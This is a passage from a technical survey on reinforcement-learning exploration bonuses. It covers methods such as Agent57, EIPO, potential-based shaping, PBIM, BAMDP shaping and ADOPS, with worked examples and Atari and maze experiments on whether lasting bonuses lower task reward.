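Each network can then adapt to the scale of its own reward. A controller also replaces the fixed division of playing time among the policies, choosing one policy at the start of each episode. The controller is a multi-armed bandit that treats each of the 32 policies as an arm and the episode's extrinsic score as the reward. It uses only recent episodes because the policies keep changing.

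The bonus in Agent57 still does not fade, but the agent can spend less time pursuing it. If exploratory policies bring higher scores early in training, the controller chooses them more often, then shifts toward task-focused policies when those do better. NGU had beaten the human benchmark in 51 of 57 Atari games. Agent57 was the first learning agent to beat it in all 57, after 78 billion frames.

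*Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) describes MEME, an agent that reached the same standard in 390 million frames. MEME trains every policy on every episode, whereas Agent57 trains each policy only on episodes it has played itself. In NGU, sharing data between policies had slightly reduced average scores in hard exploration games. Kapturowski and colleagues made sharing work with several changes that stabilise learning, such as rescaling the errors so that policies with large returns do not dominate training.

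### Learning a task from an explorer's data

*Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration* (Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues, 2022) uses two policies. The exploration policy, πₓ, acts in the environment and trains on r + λb, the extrinsic reward plus the weighted bonus. The task policy, π, trains on the same experience but receives only r. The designer keeps π at the end, so the bonus affects the final policy only through its training data.

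Those data show what happens when the agent follows πₓ, while π needs to know what would happen if it followed its own choices. One correction multiplies each update by

π(a|s)/πₓ(a|s).

If the task policy takes an action with probability 0.9 and the explorer takes it with probability 0.01, each example of that action gets a weight of 90. A few such examples can then dominate an update. Schäfer and colleagues observed that drops in performance seemed to coincide with instability in these weights.

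Q-learning, which estimates the return from each action if the agent behaves as well as possible afterwards, does not need these weights. But its estimates may be badly wrong for actions that the explorer rarely takes. The Q-learning version did poorly in one of the two test environments.

Schäfer and colleagues reduced the instability by adding a penalty for differences between the two policies. The penalty brings back part of the original conflict, because the task policy may copy some of the explorer's detours and the explorer has less freedom to look elsewhere. Training and storing a second policy also takes more computation and memory.

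Separation also cannot supply experience that the explorer never collects. In Schäfer and colleagues' Hallway environment, the agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and another 1 each time it stays there for ten steps. In many runs, the agent learned to reach the goal but then moved back and forth between the goal and the next cell. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that agents rarely discovered the reward for staying, because each step of waiting incurs a penalty of 0.01. A novelty bonus does not help, since staying in one place soon stops being new.

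The alarm machine that Viteri and colleagues designed is a more extreme case. If an explorer with a pseudo-count bonus skips the inspection, a task policy that learns only from the explorer's data has no examples of inspecting, however valuable what the inspection would reveal is for the task.

Morere and Ramos (2020), in *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL*, separate the two aims without a second acting policy. Their agent, like one using the explicit shaping method PIES, keeps separate estimates for the two kinds of return and combines them only when it chooses an action. But the weight of the exploration estimate doesn't have to follow a schedule. The designer can set it to zero at any time, and the agent immediately stops exploring. If a single estimate contained both returns, the agent would first have to unlearn the old bonuses.

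### The constraint in EIPO

Extrinsic-intrinsic policy optimisation (EIPO), the method of Chen and colleagues, also trains two policies, but it compares their task returns and uses the result to adjust the bonus. The mixed policy, π′, pursues both kinds of reward, while the task policy, π, pursues only extrinsic reward. With J for the extrinsic return and B for the total bonus, the aim is to maximise

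J(π′) + λB(π′), subject to J(π′) = max J(π).

The maximum on the right is the highest extrinsic return any policy can achieve. If the agent could satisfy this constraint exactly, the bonus would affect only the choice between policies that were equally good at the task.

The constraint is hard to enforce directly because nobody knows the best possible return in advance. Chen and colleagues therefore use a Lagrange multiplier, α ≥ 0, which acts as a price for falling short of it. For a given α, the mixed policy maximises

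(1 + α)J(π′) + λB(π′) − α max J(π).

The last term does not depend on π′, so raising α has the same effect on the mixed policy as dividing the weight of the bonus by 1 + α. In the earlier example with two levers, A gives a reward of 1 and B gives only a lasting bonus of 1.5. With α = 0, the agent prefers B. Once α is above 0.5, A is worth more than 1.5 and the agent prefers A, even though B's bonus has not changed.

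The algorithm adjusts α with the update

α ← α − η[J(π′) − J(π)],

where η is a step size and π is the task policy that the agent has learned so far. If the mixed policy earns 3 and the task policy earns 5, the bracket is −2. With η = 0.1, α rises by 0.2 and the bonus counts for less. If the mixed policy earns more than the task policy, α falls and the bonus counts for more.

EIPO alternates between two training stages. In the first, the mixed policy acts and the task policy learns from its data, and in the second, the two swap roles. EIPO switches stages when its objective stops improving, and it updates α at the end of each stage in which the mixed policy learns. Each policy can learn from the other's data only if the two behave similarly, so EIPO limits how far apart they can move in an update.

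Chen and colleagues tested EIPO on a version of their map with the distracting corridor, where randomly placed objects kept producing an RND bonus. α fell for about the first 500,000 steps, which gave the bonus more influence. It levelled off as the agent found the task reward, and rose after about a million steps. In most Atari games α increased during training, but in some it decreased, so a schedule that always lowers the bonus's weight would not suit every game.

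In practice, EIPO compares the mixed policy with the best task policy it has learned, not the best one possible. If neither policy has found the goal of a maze, both earn zero. The mixed policy can then stand in front of the noisy screen without violating the constraint, and nothing pushes α up. EIPO can stop a bonus from pulling the agent away from a reward that the task policy can already get, but it cannot guarantee that either policy will find that reward.

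### Separated exploration since 2025

Some recent methods change how the explorer's discoveries reach the task policy. *SENSEI* (2025) describes an exploration policy that collects data for a world model and has two bonuses, one for "interestingness", derived from large pretrained AI models, and one for uncertainty. Interestingness counts for more until the agent reaches a sufficiently interesting state. Uncertainty then gains weight so that the agent tries new behaviour from there.

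*Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (Cho and Tran, 2026) describes an algorithm that starts several exploratory policies as copies of one base policy. The algorithm updates each copy a few times, five in the experiments, to increase that copy's own intrinsic reward. It then measures how much extrinsic reward each copy earns and calculates how a change in the base policy would have altered that amount. It uses these calculations to update the base policy, giving more weight to the copies that earned the most.

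As a result, the base policy learns to compensate for the pull of the bonus. Suppose a single number describes a policy, with 0 best for the task and −2 best for the bonus. If each update removes a fifth of the distance to −2, the base policy settles at about 4.1, because five updates from there lead to 0. The policy to use for the task is therefore the copy after its five updates, not the base policy.

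Cho and Tran show that this procedure can find an optimal policy if some base policy and intrinsic reward lead to one in the given number of updates. More intrinsic rewards make this more likely but require more data. Fewer updates also make it more likely but reduce exploration. The method's learning signal is biased, and the method does not guarantee that every update improves performance.

*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) goes further and trains no exploration policy. It points out that earlier methods that explore first and learn a task later still use policy optimisation to maximise a bonus while exploring. The paper argues that this may be fundamentally inefficient when exploration is hard, so it uses a tree search guided by uncertainty instead.

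## The view that a bonus may last if it leaves the best policies unchanged

On a third view, a designer can keep a bonus for ever as long as its total does not favour one policy over another. By the earlier inequality, the loss in task return is at most λ[B(π′) − B(π*)], where B(π) is the discounted total of the bonuses that a policy π collects. If B is the same for every policy, the loss is zero, even if individual bonuses are large and never stop. In the maze, for example, the agent could receive a bonus for walking up to the noisy screen and lose the same amount later.

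### Payments that cancel out

Potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, has this property. The designer gives each state s a score φ(s), called its potential. For moving from s to s′, the agent receives the extra reward

F = γφ(s′) − φ(s).

If the agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted total of these payments is

[γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)] + γ[γφ(s₂) − φ(s₁)] + γ²[γφ(s₃) − φ(s₂)] + …

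The term γφ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does γ²φ(s₂). Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. After N steps, only two terms remain:

γᴺφ(s_N) − φ(s₀).

If the run never ends and the potentials are bounded, the first term tends to zero. The total is then −φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. The same calculation works from any later state, so shaping lowers the value of every action in a state s by the same amount, φ(s), and does not change their ranking.

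Suppose the maze has a corridor A with a potential of 0 and a square B in front of the screen with a potential of 10, and γ = 0.9. Moving from A to B pays 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, and moving back pays 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10. The second payment comes one step later, so a full circle earns

9 + 0.9 × (−10) = 0.

Staying at B is no better, because each step there gives a bonus of 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1. An endless series of these bonuses, starting one step after the agent arrives, is worth −9, which cancels the 9 for arriving. If the designer gave a bonus of 9 for every arrival at B and no penalty for leaving, circling forever would earn about 47.

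Bonuses that cancel out can still speed up learning, because the agent receives some of them long before it finds the goal. Ideally, φ(s) is the highest extrinsic return the agent can get from s. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and the goal is five steps away, so that φ(s) = 0.9⁴ = 0.656. A step towards the goal then earns a bonus of 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.656 = 0, and a step away from it earns 0.9 × 0.590 − 0.656 = −0.125. With this potential, an agent that looked only one step ahead would behave optimally. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* uses this fact in one of its proofs. Nobody knows the ideal potential before training, but a rough guess, such as one based on the distance to the goal, may be good enough to guide the agent. A bad guess can slow learning, but it can't change which policies are best.

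### What remains when an episode ends

If an episode ends after N steps, the term γᴺφ(s_N) remains. With γ = 0.99 and an episode of 50 steps, finishing at B adds about 6 to the total, so the agent has a reason to be in front of the screen when time runs out. Grześ solved this problem in 2017 by setting the potential to zero at the end of every episode, wherever the agent is, as Forbes, Gupta and colleagues recount in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024). An agent at B then loses 10 on the last step, whatever it does. The total is again −φ(s₀), whatever the episode's length.

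### Taking the bonus back

Most exploration bonuses depend on the agent's whole training history, so no fixed score for each state can reproduce them. The same step may pay 1 early in training and 0.1 later. But Forbes and colleagues point out that any bonus can take the form of a difference in potential if the potential may change over time. Let U be the discounted total of the bonuses still to come in the episode. The bonus at step t is then

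F_t = U_t − γU_{t+1},

which is a shaping reward with φ_t = −U_t. Merely having this form guarantees nothing. The initial potential is now −U₀, and U₀ depends on what the agent is going to do.

Their method, potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), makes the total zero by changing only the last payment. The agent receives its usual bonuses until the last step of the episode, when it receives

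−(F₀ + γF₁ + … + γᴺ⁻²F_{N−2})/γᴺ⁻¹

in place of a bonus. Discounting multiplies this repayment by γᴺ⁻¹, so it exactly offsets everything the agent received before. In an episode of three steps with γ = 0.9 and a bonus of 1 on each of the first two, the last payment is −2.35. The total is 1 + 0.9 − 0.81 × 2.35, which is zero apart from rounding.

Forbes and colleagues prove that the best policies stay the same by adding up the payments still to come at a step partway through an episode. The sum is always minus the bonuses the agent has already received. The agent's next action cannot change those bonuses, so it cannot change the sum, and the payments give no action an advantage. The proof assumes that a bonus never depends on the agent's later actions. Prediction errors and RND meet this condition, but empowerment does not.

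An agent that fully accounted for the repayment would ignore the bonus. PBIM helps only because agents learn about immediate rewards sooner than about distant ones, and Forbes and colleagues rely on this delay. They tested PBIM in a grid world in which the agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At the smallest of three bonus weights, the agent needed 1.67 million steps to learn the task with PBIM and 1.46 million with the ordinary bonus. Forbes and colleagues suggest that, in simple environments, an agent may learn to disregard the bonus before it solves the task.

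If every step but the last brings a positive bonus, taking the bonuses back in one large loss at the end can also make places that the agent reaches late in an episode look bad for a while, although these are often the places it most needs to explore. A normalised version of PBIM gives the agent the difference between each bonus and the recent average, so both the ordinary bonuses and the final deduction are about zero on average. Agents with this version learned the key-and-door task at all three bonus weights, but without normalisation they learned it only at the smallest.

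### The exploding repayment

The main practical objection to PBIM is that dividing by γᴺ⁻¹ can make the deduction that cancels a bonus very large. The deduction must grow with the delay to have the same discounted value as the original bonus. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 requires a deduction of about 2.7 after 100 steps and about 23,000 after 1,000. The longest episodes in the key-and-door task lasted 640 steps, which limits the deduction to about 620 times the bonus.

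In Montezuma's Revenge, where episodes can last 4,500 steps, the factor is on the order of 10¹⁹. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports payments of this size there. The agents almost immediately began standing still at every step, so they never explored. The proof for PBIM still holds, but it only covers which policies are best, and a neural network cannot learn from numbers this large. A γ closer to 1 would help, since with γ = 0.999 the factor after 4,500 steps is about 90.

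The repayment can also come sooner. Generalised reward matching, an extension of PBIM, lets the designer spread the repayment of each bonus over later steps in any way, provided that the agent pays back the whole bonus exactly once and never before receiving it. In the version that Forbes and colleagues tested, the agent repays each bonus after D steps, so at step t it receives

F_t − F_{t−D}/γᴰ,

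and it settles whatever it still owes at the end of the episode. If D is at least as long as the episode, this is PBIM. If D is 0, the agent repays every bonus at once and effectively has none. With D = 10 and γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 costs only 1.11.

When D = 1, a bonus that depends only on the state the agent enters becomes ordinary potential-based shaping, with a potential equal to that state's bonus divided by γ. The agent gains reward when it enters an unfamiliar state and loses reward when it leaves for a familiar one. The bonus in *BeBold* is similar, but it replaces every negative value with zero, so losses no longer cancel the gains.

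Subtracting the bonus after a short delay keeps the subtracted amount small, but it also gives the bonus less time to influence the agent. In Montezuma's Revenge, Forbes and colleagues got their best results with a delay of D = 1, though these agents still did worse than agents with an unmodified RND bonus.

### Potentials over everything the agent has seen

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, object to the repayment itself when a bonus stands for information. What the agent learns in one episode is still useful in the next, so they see no reason to cancel its value when the episode ends. They define the potential over the agent's history h, which contains every state, action and reward since training began. The extra reward at step t is

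F = γφ(h_t) − φ(h_{t−1}).

For example, φ(h) could be the number of different states the agent has seen so far. If that number is 10 and γ = 0.99, the bonus is 0.99 × 11 − 10 = 0.89 for entering a new state and 0.99 × 10 − 10 = −0.1 for entering a familiar one. Once the agent has seen all the states, say 100 of them, the bonus stays at −1 whichever state it enters, rather than fading to zero.

Over an endless training run, the bonuses telescope to −φ(h₀). Lidayan and colleagues conclude that the learning algorithm with the highest return over its whole lifetime, including the time it spends learning, is the same with and without the bonus. They also prove that only bonuses of this form guarantee this in every environment. The result is useful to researchers who train learning algorithms automatically. Most learners, however, look only for a policy with a high return in a single episode, and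 the history continues after the episode ends. This leaves a term γᴺφ(h_end), which some policies may increase more than others.

Their Theorem 4.3 deals with this term and requires a potential that is bounded and never decreases during training. For any tolerance ε, there is a training step H after which a policy the learner follows loses less than ε of extrinsic return if it is best for the augmented reward.

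The proof compares the learner's policy π′ with π*, the best policy for the task, over one episode of N steps. Both start with the same history, so φ(h_start) cancels out of the comparison. Since π′ has the higher augmented return,

J(π*) − J(π′) ≤ γᴺ[φ(end of π′) − φ(end of π*)].

Because φ is bounded and never decreases, it must converge. Late in training, φ therefore rises by less than ε during any episode the learner actually plays, so φ(end of π′) < φ(h_start) + ε. Since φ cannot fall, φ(end of π*) is at least φ(h_start), and the bracket is smaller than ε.

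The theorem does not cover policies that the learner never tries. If the learner has not visited one wing of the maze, a policy that goes there may still have a high augmented return because of the new states it would find, even if the wing is useless for the task. But the learner cannot keep collecting the bonus from such a policy, because each discovery raises φ, which has an upper limit. The theorem also gives no estimate of H. A larger weight on the bonus leaves the guarantee valid but can delay when it takes effect.

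The proof also requires all episodes to have the same length. Otherwise a constant bonus of −1 per step, as in the example with 100 states, would again encourage the agent to end its episode early. Lidayan and colleagues therefore add up the bonuses the agent would have received in the remaining steps and give it the sum when the episode ends.

The number of different states visited qualifies if the environment is finite, and so does any record, such as the greatest distance the agent has ever reached. Lidayan and colleagues also include information gathered, meaning the fall in the agent's uncertainty since the start of training. However, a surprising observation can make an agent less certain. If it shifts the agent's beliefs about two hypotheses from 90–10 to 50–50, the entropy rises from 0.47 bits to 1 bit. Using the highest certainty so far as the potential avoids this problem. The total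 information may also grow without limit, as when someone keeps flipping a coin of unknown bias and learns the bias ever more precisely. The theorem does not strictly apply there, but the argument still works if the gain per episode tends to zero.

A potential equal to the latest prediction error does not qualify, because it can go down as well as up. It is high while the agent watches the noisy screen and drops when the agent looks away, so the agent would get more reward by ending each episode in front of the screen. The entropy of the current policy fails for the same reason.

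### A safe version of curiosity

Lidayan and colleagues show how to convert a prediction-error bonus by splitting it into two potentials:

- The first measures how unfamiliar the current state is. It is the error of a frozen model that predicts features of that state, much like RND without further training.
- The second measures how much the agent has learned about how its world works. It is the best accuracy so far of the agent's prediction model on a fixed set of test transitions, which Lidayan and colleagues smooth so that it rises gradually.

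The first potential is an ordinary potential over states, so an agent that walks up to the screen and stays there gains nothing overall, as long as the designer sets this potential to zero when an episode ends. The second potential can never decrease, and it has an upper limit because the prediction error on the test transitions cannot fall below zero. Watching random pictures soon stops improving the model, so it stops earning a bonus. The designer can update the frozen model and the test transitions occasionally, but only between episodes, and the test transitions must stay the same long enough for the second potential to settle.

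Lidayan and colleagues tested this in a row of eight states, with the only reward at the far end. In the second and third states, the agent could "watch TV", which moved it at random to one of these two states. An agent with a strong enough prediction-error bonus reliably learned to watch TV and earned almost no task reward. With the converted bonus, the agent found the reward sooner than without any bonus and kept collecting it. Each potential also helped when used alone.

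The test shows that the conversion can remove the trap, but it is weaker evidence of how well the new bonus guides an agent. Lidayan and colleagues wrote the frozen model by hand, with an error of 0 in the first state, 1 in the next three and 3 in the last four, so the first potential already pointed towards the reward.

### Correcting a bonus only where it matters

All the methods so far are designed to give every policy the same total bonus, or nearly the same. This is stricter than necessary to keep the best policies unchanged. For example, a bonus that doubles the task reward gives better policies a larger total without changing which policies are best. Forbes and colleagues prove that generalised reward matching cannot produce such a bonus. Their own method, action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), allows the totals to differ and changes a bonus only if that bonus would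 reverse a preference.

ADOPS relies on estimates of the extrinsic return and the bonus total, which the agent learns separately. Let V_E and V_I be the extrinsic return and the bonus total that the agent expects from its current state under its current policy. Let Q_E be the extrinsic return if it first takes a particular action, F the bonus for that action, and V_I′ the bonus total it expects from the next state. The quantity

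Ω = (V_E + V_I) − (Q_E + F + γV_I′)

is the amount by which the action's combined value falls short of what the policy achieves on average. ADOPS then adds a correction to F:

- If the action is worse than average for the task (Q_E < V_E), the correction is min(0, Ω − ε), where ε is a tiny positive number. This lowers the bonus just enough to keep the action's combined value below average.
- If the action is at least as good as average for the task (Q_E ≥ V_E), the correction is max(0, Ω). This raises the bonus just enough to keep the action's combined value from falling below average.

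Suppose an agent in the maze is equally likely to step towards the screen or towards the goal. The step towards the screen is worth 4 for the task and 5 in bonuses, for a combined value of 9. The step towards the goal is worth 6 for the task and 1 in bonuses, for a combined value of 7. The average combined value is 8, so ADOPS raises the goal's bonus by 1 and lowers the screen's by slightly more than 1, which makes the goal better by a small amount, ε. If the screen were worth only 2 in bonuses, its combined value would be 6, already below the goal's 7. ADOPS would then change nothing, and the agent could keep the whole bonus for as long as training lasts.

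ADOPS is consistent with the theorem that only potential-based rewards are safe in every environment, because the theorem concerns fixed reward formulas and ADOPS adapts its correction to the task values in each environment. ADOPS does not require episodes, and the bonus can depend on the agent's future actions.

The proof that ADOPS preserves the best policies depends on two main assumptions. The first is that the value estimates are accurate. Forbes and colleagues argue that small errors have limited effects, but ε was only 0.0000001 in their experiments, so even a small error may decide which of two nearly equal actions ADOPS favours. The estimates are least accurate early in training, when the agent most needs to explore. A variant called ADOPES therefore starts with the unmodified bonus and gradually phases in the correction, whereas the explicit shaping method PIES phases out the bonus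 itself.

The second assumption is that the learner settles only on stable policies. A policy is unstable if changing a single action in a single state gives another policy that is better under any mixture of the two. ADOPS needs this assumption because it compares actions with the agent's current policy, which may be bad. After the correction, the best action for the task looks at least as good as an inferior one if the agent currently takes the inferior action, and strictly better if the agent currently takes the best action. A learner that tries both should therefore end up with the best action.

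Forbes and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for any competent learner. But a learner that has never been next to the goal cannot discover that one more step would bring a reward. The assumption therefore presupposes some of the exploration that the bonus is supposed to produce. An ideal version of ADOPS avoids the assumption by comparing each action with the best policy for the task, but this requires values that nobody has before the task is solved.

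### Tasks in which the bonus needs no correction

In some tasks, such as the dictated sequence in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, an agent can earn more bonus only by doing the task better. The proof relies on two features of that task: the agent sees the same screen throughout as it reproduces the k symbols in reverse order, and its first mistake ends the episode. A mistake therefore changes what the agent sees only by ending the episode sooner. All the best policies for the task also collect the same total bonus, so the bonus cannot favour one of them over another.

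If the reward comes only at the end, in proportion to the number of correct symbols, the proof also needs a high enough γ. A longer run of correct symbols earns a larger reward but may delay it. With k = 10 and γ = 0.8, an agent that makes a mistake after four correct symbols has a return of 0.8⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 0.16, counted from the start of the reproduction. An agent that gets all ten right has a return of 0.8⁹ ≈ 0.13, so even without a bonus, the agent would do better to make a deliberate mistake.

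The proof covers the bonus E3B, which rewards observations that differ from earlier ones in the same episode. It covers NovelD only approximately, because that bonus also depends on the observation that follows an action. The difference is at most λ times the bonus for one first visit. The proof does not cover a bonus for the entropy of the agent's actions, because that bonus depends on how the agent chooses rather than on what it sees, and could reward the agent for sometimes picking a wrong symbol. The proof would also fail if the agent could watch a noisy screen instead of reproducing the sequence, because it could then collect more bonus without getting more symbols right.

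## What experiments show about keeping or removing a bonus

Experiments are needed to find out whether a lasting bonus lowers the task reward and what the drawbacks are of removing or neutralising it. A proof about the best policies doesn't show how much reward an agent will earn in a training run of limited length. Most of the Atari scores below come from agents that others, such as Agent57, have since outperformed, but comparisons between agents with the same training are still useful.

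### Environments in which a lasting bonus does harm

Lidayan and colleagues tested an agent on 100 levers, one of which yielded a reward of 10 per pull while the others yielded nothing. The agent learned with DQN, an algorithm that uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action, and sometimes pulled a random lever. In one version, it also received a bonus equal to ten times the entropy of its last ten pulls. Like other entropy bonuses, this one never fades.

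In 32 runs, agents with the entropy bonus kept switching between the rewarded lever and the others. An agent that always pulls the rewarded lever earns 10 per step and no bonus. An agent that cycles through ten different levers, including the rewarded one, earns an average task reward of 1 per step plus a bonus of 10 × ln 10, or about 23, using natural logarithms. The total of about 24 is the highest average that any mix of levers can give, so the best policy for the augmented reward earns a tenth of the possible task reward. The agents saw the same state at every step and could not plan such a cycle, but their switching still earned more augmented reward and less task reward than always pulling the rewarded lever would have.

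Another group of agents received a potential-based bonus whose potential was the number of different levers tried so far. They tried more levers than agents without a bonus and still settled on the one that gave a reward.

A badly chosen bonus can also make an agent explore too little. In a second experiment, Lidayan and colleagues trained a learning algorithm to produce agents for a game with two levers and ten pulls. One lever, chosen at random, gave a reward with probability 0.9, and the other with probability 0.1. The bonus was the number of times the agent had pulled whichever lever first gave a reward. In ten runs, training led to agents that kept pulling that lever even when it was the worse one. When the same number was used as a potential, training went faster and still led to the best strategy.

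The third test used Mountain Car, where the car has to back up one slope to gain enough speed for the other. Each step gives a reward of −1, and an episode ends at the goal or after 200 steps. Lidayan and colleagues added a bonus for the car's distance from the lowest point of the valley. In ten runs with PPO, a widely used algorithm that changes the policy in small steps, the car climbed further early in training than it did without the bonus. Later it learned to avoid the goal, where the bonuses would have stopped. Ignoring discounting, avoiding the goal increases the total reward only if the remaining bonuses average more than 1 per step.

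Using the car's current distance as the potential removed its reason to avoid the goal but did not speed up learning, possibly because the car loses the reward as soon as it rolls back. When the potential was a smoothed record of the greatest distance so far, the car learned to reach the goal sooner than without a bonus, and it kept reaching it.

Lidayan and colleagues chose these bonuses to illustrate their theory, and the harmful ones do not measure novelty. The corridor test by Chen and colleagues used an ordinary RND bonus, which stayed high because of objects that moved in every episode. The agent saw only a 5 × 5 area around itself and received a reward of 1 for every step it spent at a spot at the top of the map. Over five runs of 50 million frames, the RND agent earned less than an agent trained on the task reward alone.

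EIPO, which adjusts the weight of the bonus by comparing the task returns of two policies, did slightly better than task-only training. Chen and colleagues suggest that the task-only agent failed to find the goal in some runs because it had no bonus to guide it. If so, the bonus helped agents find the goal but hurt performance when nothing limited its influence.

### Gains in a few Atari games and losses in others

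Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, warned that success in Montezuma's Revenge poorly predicts success in other games. They added several bonuses to the same learning algorithm, Rainbow, and trained each agent five times per game for 200 million frames. They tuned the bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge, where the ε-greedy agent did badly and an agent with a pseudo-count bonus reached 5,000 points. But in five of six hard exploration games, agents with a bonus did no better than ε-greedy agents, and in Gravitar they did clearly worse.

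Taïga and colleagues also tested five games that Atari researchers often use for tuning, four of which need little exploration. The pseudo-count bonus lowered the score in every game except Seaquest. RND and a prediction-error bonus only matched ε-greedy.

Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) reported a fuller study of 60 games in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*. They found that bonuses raised scores in a few games and lowered them by roughly as much in others. They then tuned the pseudo-count and RND bonuses on five other games instead of Montezuma's Revenge. The pseudo-count agent's advantage over ε-greedy in Seaquest rose from 120% to 140%, but neither bonus did better in easy games outside the tuning set. Training for up to 1 billion frames did not help the bonuses in the hard games either.

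Lasting bonuses do not explain all of these losses. The pseudo-count bonus fades as the agent returns to familiar frames, yet it caused the largest losses in the easy games. Bonuses based on prediction error, which can last forever, caused smaller ones.

Chen and colleagues measured how reliably an RND bonus improves performance. They trained agents in 61 Atari games, with at least five runs per method and game, for about 49 million frames in most games. They estimated the probability that a run with the bonus would beat a task-only run in a randomly chosen game. It was 0.49, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.52, so a run with the bonus was about as likely to do worse as to do better. This measure ignores the size of each win or loss, so a very large gain in Montezuma's Revenge counts no more than a narrow loss in another game.

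Chen and colleagues found no single value of the bonus weight λ that helped consistently when they tried several in a selection of games, some of which favoured RND and some task-only training. For example, a weight that made the bonus about as large as the task reward greatly improved RND's score in James Bond but lowered it in Yars' Revenge.

In the game James Bond, which researchers class as easy to explore, an agent with RND's usual bonus weight did much worse than one trained on the task reward alone. But an agent whose weighted bonus exceeded its task reward did better than one whose bonus was far smaller than the task reward. So an easy game may need more than a light bonus, and a low score with a bonus is not enough to show that the bonus was too large.

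### Mazes that agents can solve without a bonus

In *Minding Motivation*, Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025) chose mostly small mazes that an agent can learn from the task reward alone, so that they could compare behaviour with and without a bonus. They tested three bonuses: 1/√n, the entropy of the policy and a prediction error. They also tested each bonus with generalised reward matching, which subtracts each bonus after a delay. They ran each combination ten times per maze. The settings imply about 2 million frames per run, though the paper also gives lengths of 10 million and 20.48 million.

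The results differed from maze to maze:

- In a small maze with a key and a locked door, eight of the ten agents without a bonus learned the task. Agents with a bonus found the maximum reward earlier, and those with the count bonus were the fastest.
- In a maze where the agent had to open a red door and then a blue one, eight agents succeeded without a bonus. All ten succeeded with the count bonus, and all ten with the prediction-error bonus. With the entropy bonus, agents learned to reach the red door but seemed to ignore the blue one.
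- In a maze with four rooms and a randomly placed goal, all three bonuses lowered the average reward. Agents with the entropy bonus, for example, spent too long searching inside rooms.
- In an empty room, agents with the entropy bonus mostly learned the best route, along the top wall and down the side. Agents without a bonus sometimes took a slower route.
- In a larger version of the key-and-door maze, only the count bonus led to success. Four of ten agents learned the task with the plain bonus and six of ten with reward matching.

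The entropy bonus improved the final behaviour in one maze and worsened it in another. In the four rooms, reward matching removed the loss for the entropy bonus but not for the other two bonuses.

Villalobos-Arias and colleagues also measured how much each bonus changed the agent's movements. They compared how often agents with and without a bonus occupied each square, on a scale from 0 (identical patterns) to 2 (no squares in common). The three plain bonuses gave values between 0.27 and 0.99. With reward matching, the values ranged from 0.32 to 0.79, although reward matching does not change which policies are best.

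This is consistent with the guarantee, which concerns the best policies, because many of these agents had not found one by the end of training. Two equally good policies can also take different routes. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues don't compare separate runs without a bonus with one another, so some of the difference may be ordinary variation between runs.

The dictated sequence is a cleaner test because a bonus based on the agent's observations doesn't change which policies are best there. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* reports that adding such a bonus raised or lowered performance by at most 0.08.

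### Removing the bonus in Montezuma's Revenge

Forbes and colleagues ran the most direct test of what agents lose when a bonus is removed. They trained agents in Montezuma's Revenge with PPO and an RND bonus, then tried several ways to stop the bonus from distorting the final policy. The explicit shaping method PIES phases the bonus out; in their version, its weight fell linearly from 1 to 0 by the middle of training. PBIM subtracted all the bonuses at the end of the episode, and reward matching subtracted each one a step later. ADOPS corrects a bonus only where it would reverse a preference between actions, and its variant ADOPES introduces these corrections gradually.

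The table compares each method with plain RND at the end of training. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two methods were equally good.

| Method | Runs | Task return compared with plain RND | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIES | 20 | Lower | 0.059 |
| PBIM | 1 for each version | No points at all | Not tested |
| Reward matching, normalised | 10 | Lower | 0.009 |
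| Reward matching, not normalised | 10 | Lower | 0.031 |
| ADOPES | 20 | Higher | 0.038 |

PIES did well at first, but its score fell quickly as the bonus's weight approached zero and did not recover in the second half of training. Forbes and colleagues think PIES can either preserve the best policies or let the agent make good use of the bonus, but struggles to do both.

PIES probably started well simply because it was, for a while, RND with a lighter bonus. Its bonus weight began at the same value as plain RND's and then fell. The standard weight of 1 may have been too high, since ADOPES with half the usual weight also learned faster than the other agents.

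The way Forbes and colleagues scaled the task reward may have contributed. The original RND agent received a task reward of 1 for any gain in points. Forbes and colleagues instead divided the points by 1,000, so a gain of 100 points counted as 0.1. This made the bonus larger relative to the reward for small gains.

Comparing PIES with ADOPES gives the best evidence that losing the bonus caused the drop. Both start with the full RND bonus, but only ADOPES still gives the agent a bonus at the end, and it finished far ahead (p = 0.0000024). Its lead over plain RND is much less certain. All three versions of ADOPS had higher average returns than RND, but only one difference was statistically significant (p = 0.038). That difference would not be significant under a standard correction for three comparisons, which requires a p-value below 0.017.

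Even a drop in performance after a bonus is removed has several possible explanations. The agent may have forgotten how to reach distant rewards and, without the bonus, had little to help it find them again. It may also have needed more training, because learning from rare task rewards alone can be very slow, even though the second half of training was as long as the first. Or the bonus may have been supplying rewards along routes where points are far apart, as it did for the most exploratory policy of Never Give Up.

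None of these explanations contradicts the theory behind PIES, which does not guarantee that the agent will reach an optimal policy. To distinguish forgetting from too little training time, researchers could lower the bonus more slowly, extend the second half of training, or restore the bonus and see how quickly the score recovers.

PBIM failed because its repayments exploded. ADOPES has no such repayments and scored higher than RND, but the higher score does not show that its agents found the best policy.

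### Decaying and adjustable weights in other games

Phasing out a bonus hurts performance in Montezuma's Revenge, but not in every game. Chen and colleagues also tested a bonus whose weight falls linearly to a preset minimum. Across the Atari games, it did better than plain RND.

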